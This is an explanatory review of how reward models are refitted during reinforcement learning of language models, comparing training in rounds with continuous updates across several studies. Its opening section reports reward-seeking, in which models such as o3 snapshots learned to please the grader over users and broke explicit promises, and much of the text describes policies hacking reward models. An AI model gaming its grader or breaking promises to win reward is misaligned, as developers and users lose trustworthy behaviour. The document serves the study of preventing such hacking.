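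The judges can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models a person's reward function as depending on a parameter $\theta$ that the AI can affect. The same event can then be good under one value of $\theta$ and bad under another, and existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence on people. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The $r^*$ in the error identity is then no longer a fixed standard, and someone has to decide whether to use the person's reward function from before or after the influence.

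### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. (A grader is any process that scores the policy's outputs, such as a reward model.) *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this behaviour reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

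They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs about the grader. One set of documents says that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other says that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then get a task they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The difference in their behaviour measures how much it depends on their beliefs about the grader.

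They applied the test to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training:

| Snapshot | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, models became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its rewards shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

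The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse, because one general strategy of pleasing the grader replaces many separate habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

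Neither the main results listed by Højmark and colleagues nor the summary of Apollo Research's framework includes a test with a reward model that changes during training. We can therefore only infer how refitting affects reward-seeking, and the arguments support different conclusions.

Updating the reward model should favour reward-seeking, but only if the policy can tell what the current version rewards. A policy that aims for whatever the current version rewards would do well under every version, while a policy with fixed habits has to relearn them after each update. Some o3 snapshots had clues about what was rewarded, including a grading script left in their working directory. A policy that sees only its prompt would have to discover what each new version rewards by trial and error, like any other policy.

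Refitting also removes some of the cases where pleasing the grader differs from doing the right thing, so the policy gains less by distinguishing the two. But it can't select against a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts the judges' decisions, because that policy gets the maximum reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what such a model believes the grader rewards. In that case, a refit that closed one loophole would teach the policy to avoid that one, and the policy would keep using any others that the judges couldn't see.

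## For language models, should the reward model be updated in rounds or continuously?

The evidence doesn't favour either schedule in general. An update helps if it brings new information about what people want and arrives before the policy has settled into exploiting the old reward model. Both schedules can fail on either point.

People can label answers between rounds, but they are too slow to label a new batch every few training steps. Continuous updating, or co-training, therefore gets its labels from a program that checks answers, another language model, or the reward model's own scores.

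### Training in rounds

Updating in rounds came first. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. Their reward models had been unreliable on high-scoring answers because the earlier data contained few of them. In each round, they restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model.

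Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes training five successive chat models as human comparisons arrived in weekly batches. The third model, trained only on answers sampled from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested which parts of this practice matter in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on those choices and used PPO to train a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version of the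 experiment with eight random seeds.

The KL penalty was so weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001, that a policy at a KL divergence of 200 from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward. These results therefore apply to very heavy optimisation. In the first round, the true reward collapsed to below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range, however the team combined the comparisons.

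Training the reward model on every past comparison worked best. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as much data as the others, which explains much of its advantage. The extra computation is modest at this scale. One pass over the data in each of the four rounds covers 10,000 comparisons in total, instead of 4,000. The gap would widen with more rounds.

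Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the old reward models instead of the old data. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters to make a single network. Averaging parameters takes the least compute during policy training because only one network scores each answer. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters improved little on using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from keeping all the data.

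In the news-summary example, averaging the scores of several reward models gives a different result from taking the lowest score. Suppose three reward models resemble the old one and a fourth has been trained on the new judgements. The summary with an invented fact still has the higher average, 1.25 to 1.13. If the lowest score is used instead, the short accurate summary wins by 1.0 to −1.0, because one model's low score for the invented fact is enough to bring the minimum down. But the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary. If the fourth model's scores were all 4 points higher, the lowest score would always come from the other three models, and the summary with the invented fact would win. Engineers who use the lowest score therefore need to put the models on a common scale first.

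Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy over long training.

They also tried a compromise, which interpolates between the parameters at the start and end of the previous round:

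$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k+1} = \theta^{\text{start}}_k + \eta\,\big(\theta^{\text{end}}_k - \theta^{\text{start}}_k\big)$$

At $\eta = 1$ the policy continues, and at $\eta = 0$ it restarts. At $\eta = 0.5$ it keeps half of the change from every round, including any harmful change. Interpolated policies improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarted ones within four rounds, and the worst-affected seeds never recovered. Interpolated policies did better with the larger reward model, probably because it was harder to exploit.

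Restarting the policy and keeping old comparisons complement each other, because a restarted policy repeats its early behaviour in every round and the reward model still has to score that behaviour correctly. In the HalfCheetah experiments of McKinney and colleagues, a reward model fitted mostly to good running gave misleading rewards to a new policy. The drawback of restarting is that each policy has to relearn everything within one round.

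The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the small and large reward models, because averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers. In every round the two distributions diverged again once the policy was far from its starting point.

### Refreshing the reward model while the policy continues

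Training the same policy after the reward model changes can work. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, refreshed the reward model every few hundred steps and never restarted the policy. A stronger language model served as the expert. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters). In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5.

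The expert wrote a critique of each answer and then gave a score. The reward model, which started as a copy of the policy, learned to write critiques before scoring too. At each refresh, the expert judged new answers from the current policy, and the reward model was trained on these judgements.

Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which takes on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. For stories, that improvement was 39 points out of 100. The table gives the main results for stories:

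| Reward model | Expert judgements at the start | Added at each refresh | Steps between refreshes | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | – | – | – | 8% |
| Learns from critiques, heavy labelling | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Learns from critiques, light labelling | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Learns from critiques, very light labelling | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |

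The experiment plans needed even fewer judgements. With 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 250 steps, Haiku gained the full improvement.

The content of the feedback mattered as much as the schedule. When the reward model learned only the expert's scores, with as much data as in the heavy version, each refresh brought it back into line with the expert, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. It would need refreshing at least four times as often as the 800-step schedule allows. However, the score-only model also didn't write a critique before scoring, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the richer training data and the extra reasoning.

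Rewriting the reward model's instructions required fewer expert judgements but was less effective. A strong model wrote a grading rubric from ten expert examples, and the team replaced the rubric when the expert's scores fell. This used about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of the number the full method used, and achieved up to 35% of that method's improvement for stories. Nearly all of that gain came by the first replacement, and later rubrics didn't help. For experiment plans, the evolving rubric did no better than the original instructions.

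Ye and Benton had the expert judge 100 answers after every 50 steps of this version, because they found that overoptimised policies were hard to repair. This finding agrees with the results from updating in rounds. The policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment had 6,000 steps to exploit a small reward model before it was refitted, whereas the better reward models here usually got new data before serious hacking began. A restart therefore seems most valuable when the reward model is corrected only after serious hacking has begun.

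The same work suggests that engineers could refit the reward model when the correlation between its scores and the expert's on answers to the same prompt drops, instead of after a fixed number of steps. As in the Price equation, training should raise the expert's average score for as long as this correlation is positive. However, the expert's scores sometimes fell while it was still positive, and measuring the correlation cleanly takes about 1,000 expert judgements. The results also come from only one or two runs per method.

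### Using a checker at every step

For mathematics, a program can supply new labels at almost no cost. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used this to update a reward model at every training step. Their reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the reward model scores them.
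2. GRPO updates the policy with those scores.
3. A program called Math-Verify compares the answers with the reference. Cooper picks one of the matching answers at random as the good example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't mark the rewrite as wrong, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss and learns to score the original above the corrupted version.

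Cooper depends on Math-Verify rarely accepting wrong answers. In a test with 549 correct answers, Math-Verify accepted 345 of them and only 15 wrong ones, so 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. But it also rejected 204 correct answers, often because of unusual formatting, and these made up 28% of all its rejections. Using rejected answers as bad examples would have trained the reward model to treat many correct answers as wrong, so Cooper generates its bad examples instead.

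The table compares training with Math-Verify's verdict alone, with a frozen copy of the reward model, and with Cooper. The numbers are percentages of problems solved, and the averages are calculated from the five scores.

| Model and test | Before training | Math-Verify | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.4 | 30.8 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP | 84.6 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 87.7 |
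| MATH500 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 58.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 23.2 |
| Math Odyssey | 39.3 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 44.2 |
| **Average** | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B: GSM8K | 50.4 | 56.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| SVAMP | 71.3 | 72.2 | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| MATH500 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 20.7 | 34.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 6.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Math Odyssey | 34.8 | 40.0 | 7.4 | 40.0 |
| **Average** | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

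The August 2025 version of the paper gives 38.91 as the average for the frozen Qwen run, but the five scores in that row average 29.2. The frozen reward model therefore lowered the average by about 25 points, instead of the 16 that the paper's text suggests.

Updating prevented that collapse. The frozen model's scores for the policy rose to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy fell, while Cooper's stayed near 0.5. But Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point on average, so engineers could do nearly as well on problems like these without a reward model. Cooper would be more useful where a checker can confirm some good answers but misses many others.

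Hong and colleagues report that the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout, which shows that the updates didn't damage it. But this accuracy doesn't explain the resistance to hacking, because the frozen model scored 89.4% on the same test and the policy still exploited it.

Cooper also has a weakness once the policy has gone wrong. The bad examples used to train its reward model are corrupted versions of correct answers, never the policy's actual exploits. If only 1% of the policy's answers to a question are correct, a group of 16 contains a correct one about 15% of the time, and otherwise the reward model isn't updated on that question. Updates therefore become rare when they are most needed, so Cooper has to prevent hacking early.

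Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, combined a checker with a reward for every token. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the policy and defines the reward for token $y_t$ as

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier model. The sum of these rewards is the score for the whole answer. At each step, PRIME trains $\pi_\phi$ to give high totals to answers that the checker accepts and low totals to the rest. It therefore learns a reward for each token without anyone labelling individual tokens or steps. The policy's advantage adds this learned reward to the checker's own verdict, so the checker still pulls the policy in the right direction when the learned part is wrong.

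After 240 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven tests of mathematics and programming. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for training on the checker's verdict alone, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1, so PRIME's lead is about 3 points instead of 4. PRIME led by 5 points on MATH-500 and tied on AIME 2024.

That comparison shows the value of a reward for every token, but not the value of updating the reward model. Cui and colleagues compared frozen and updated reward models and concluded that updating was key to PRIME's success. In the best version, the reward model started as a copy of the policy's own initial model. A reward model that had already been trained on extra answers gave worse results, even with updates.

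Rewards for individual steps are risky without such updates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that a policy can severely hack these rewards in reinforcement learning, and that rewards for the whole answer sometimes work better.

A frozen reward model doesn't always fail, however. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies against a frozen critic without a checker. When the policy received the critic's continuous score, every run eventually declined as the policy exploited the critic's biases about length. When the score was reduced to pass or fail, training stayed stable but didn't reach the peak that continuous scores had reached before the decline. The critic's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. Hong and colleagues found that pass-or-fail scores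 made little difference with Cooper, but they didn't report trying them with the frozen reward model. A simple threshold might have prevented some of the collapse they saw with that model.

### Updating without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every step without outside labels. The reward model takes both the policy's answer and its internal activations as input. At first, its score depends mostly on its original representation of the text, and the activations get more weight as training goes on.

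After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer in each group to the lowest-scoring one. An additional loss spreads the scores within each group further apart. Only a small part of the network changes, so the updates add little computation.

The results are surprisingly good. The dialogue columns below give length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and the last column gives win rates for summaries of Reddit posts. Every row uses GRPO to train the policy.

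| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen 3B | Dialogue, Llama 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Frozen after extra training on labelled pairs | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Final layer updated on its own scores | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

The activations seem essential. Replacing them with random noise in a related run cut the dialogue win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for a frozen reward model. Without them, updating the reward model on its own scores helped slightly on dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries by 8 points.

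The accuracy of R2M's reward model on held-out comparisons labelled by GPT-4 also rose, from 72.3% for the original model to between 77% and 79%. A reward model can improve without new labels because one that ranks 72% of ordinary pairs correctly should be right more often about the best and worst answers in a group, so its own rankings of those pairs can be useful training data.

They can't correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. In the news-summary example, the old model gives its highest score to the summary with an invented fact. R2M's training pair would mark that summary as the better one, and the update would widen the gap between the two scores. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors in the scores cancel on average, which is reasonable, but optimisation pushes a policy that exploits a reward model towards errors that don't cancel.

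Because the reward model reads the policy's activations, the same text can also earn different rewards when different policies write it. Training could then reinforce activations that raise the score without improving the answer. The benchmarks show that this didn't ruin the policies in these experiments, but longer runs would test this better.

### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model frozen and change the reward around it. Their method, Dynalize, has a large language model look for suspicious patterns in the policy's answers and write a description of each one. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list. With $h_j = 1$ if the answer shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

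$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \sum_j h_j$$

Every five steps, the large model reads 32 answers and their scores, and can add one penalty. The method removes a penalty when no answer in a batch triggers it. Both run in the background, so policy training doesn't have to pause.

The tests used a policy with 35 billion parameters and lasted 200 steps. One task was counselling, with a reward model trained on preferences from clinical psychologists' annotations, and the other was creative writing. Separate benchmarks measured quality:

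| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither is a serious fault in a single answer, so a reward model that scores one answer at a time misses the repetition, but comparing many answers at once makes it obvious.

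The main counselling results may be biased, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. When Baldo and colleagues used Kimi-K3 as the judge instead, Dynalize still led by about half a point at the final checkpoint.

They also tested whether an ordinary refit would have prevented the reward hacking. They made about 15,000 new pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the discovered patterns, added them to the original 30,000 comparisons, and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained on the refitted model still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. This is direct evidence that refitting can change the form of reward hacking without removing it. But they refitted the model only once, and the preferred answers had to score well under the original reward model, so the new data may have carried over some of its biases.

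Dynalize can penalise a pattern only after it has spread. The large model reads two answers from each of 16 groups and must find the pattern in at least two groups. If a pattern appears independently in 10% of answers, a check has an 84% chance of sampling it in two or more groups, but at 1% the chance is 4%.

AI laboratories have used related methods. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a language model that judges open-ended answers against rubrics. Moonshot kept updating this judge during reinforcement learning, using tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that its improved judgement would carry over to tasks without them. The Allen Institute for AI trained its research assistant DR Tulu (2025) with rubrics that change during training. For each question, a language model compares the policy's current answers and writes new criteria that distinguish them.

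### What keeps the reward model honest

The methods differ most in where their new information comes from:

| Method | New information | Time between updates | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, as in Wolf and colleagues | Comparisons by people or a stand-in | 6,000 policy steps | Labels; retraining both models |
| Ye and Benton | Critiques by a stronger model | 250–800 steps | Thousands of expert judgements |
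| Cooper | A checker and corrupted answers | 1 step | Reward-model training; assistant model |
| PRIME | A checker | 1 step | Training a second language model |
| R2M | None from outside | 1 step | Small |
| Dynalize | A language model's list of faults | 5 steps or more | A judge for every answer |

Updating the reward model with little delay helps only if the new information is correct. R2M updates as often as Cooper, but has no outside check on whether its reward model is wrong. It therefore has the least protection against the failure described earlier, in which the policy and reward model gradually come to rely on the same shortcuts. Occasional outside checks, such as the 100 expert judgements every 50 steps in Ye and Benton's work, would at least show when this had happened.

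Expert demonstrations can also anchor the reward model. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) refits the reward in each iteration to distinguish an expert's recorded behaviour from that of all past policies. Using all past policies, not just the latest, should stop the policy from returning to an old mistake. The recordings are fixed, so the policy can't influence them, but they provide little information about situations the expert never encountered.

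Most of this evidence comes from small models, and none of these controlled experiments collected new human judgements while the policy was training. Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge, Ye and Benton used Claude, and Cooper and PRIME used programs. Unlike a person, a simulated judge doesn't get tired or change its mind, and the experiments often used the same kind of judge to measure the final result. Only the early industrial work by Anthropic and Meta relied on new human comparisons throughout, and neither project ran a controlled test of continuous updating.

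### Comparing the two schedules directly

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* tested both schedules in the same setting. A Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices from a simulated judge they built from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The periodic version retrained the reward model after every 25,600 comparisons (400 batches of 64), and the online version updated it after every batch.

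Updating in rounds and updating continuously both did much better than collecting all the comparisons from the initial policy, but the team plotted the results without stating the size of the difference between the two methods. They report that shorter rounds work better, but that the computation needed for retraining limits how short the rounds can be. Each round starts both models afresh and trains them on all the data so far. Collecting 200,000 comparisons would take about eight rounds, and the reward model would process 14,400 batches in total, compared with about 3,100 in the continuous version. Halving the length of the rounds would nearly double the 14,400.

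The team kept online training from collapsing with a small change to the policy update. The original update takes a pair of answers, raises the probability of the one that the reward model rates higher, and lowers the other's by an equal weight. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer's weight is 0.2 and the other's is −0.2. The team added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both weights. With a constant of 0.05, the weights would be 0.25 and −0.15. This plausibly helps because lowering an answer's probability moves probability to text that the policy hasn't produced and the reward model hasn't rated. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

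The largest gain came from choosing which answers to compare. The best version gave the reward model 100 extra output networks and asked the judge about the pair of answers on which they disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as training on 200,000 comparisons from the initial policy. Neither the periodic version nor the plain online one matched this method, according to the newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, choosing clips by disagreement sometimes made results worse, and in Ye and Benton's, the choice of answers did not affect how well the reward model matched the expert.

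Even this study can't isolate the effect of updating more often. The periodic policy restarted in every round, while the online policy kept training without restarts. The online version also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, whereas the periodic one used random pairs. A cleaner experiment would use the same policy update and the same number of comparisons, and vary only the time between reward-model updates. It would also run each schedule with and without restarts, since Wolf and colleagues found that restarting made a large difference.
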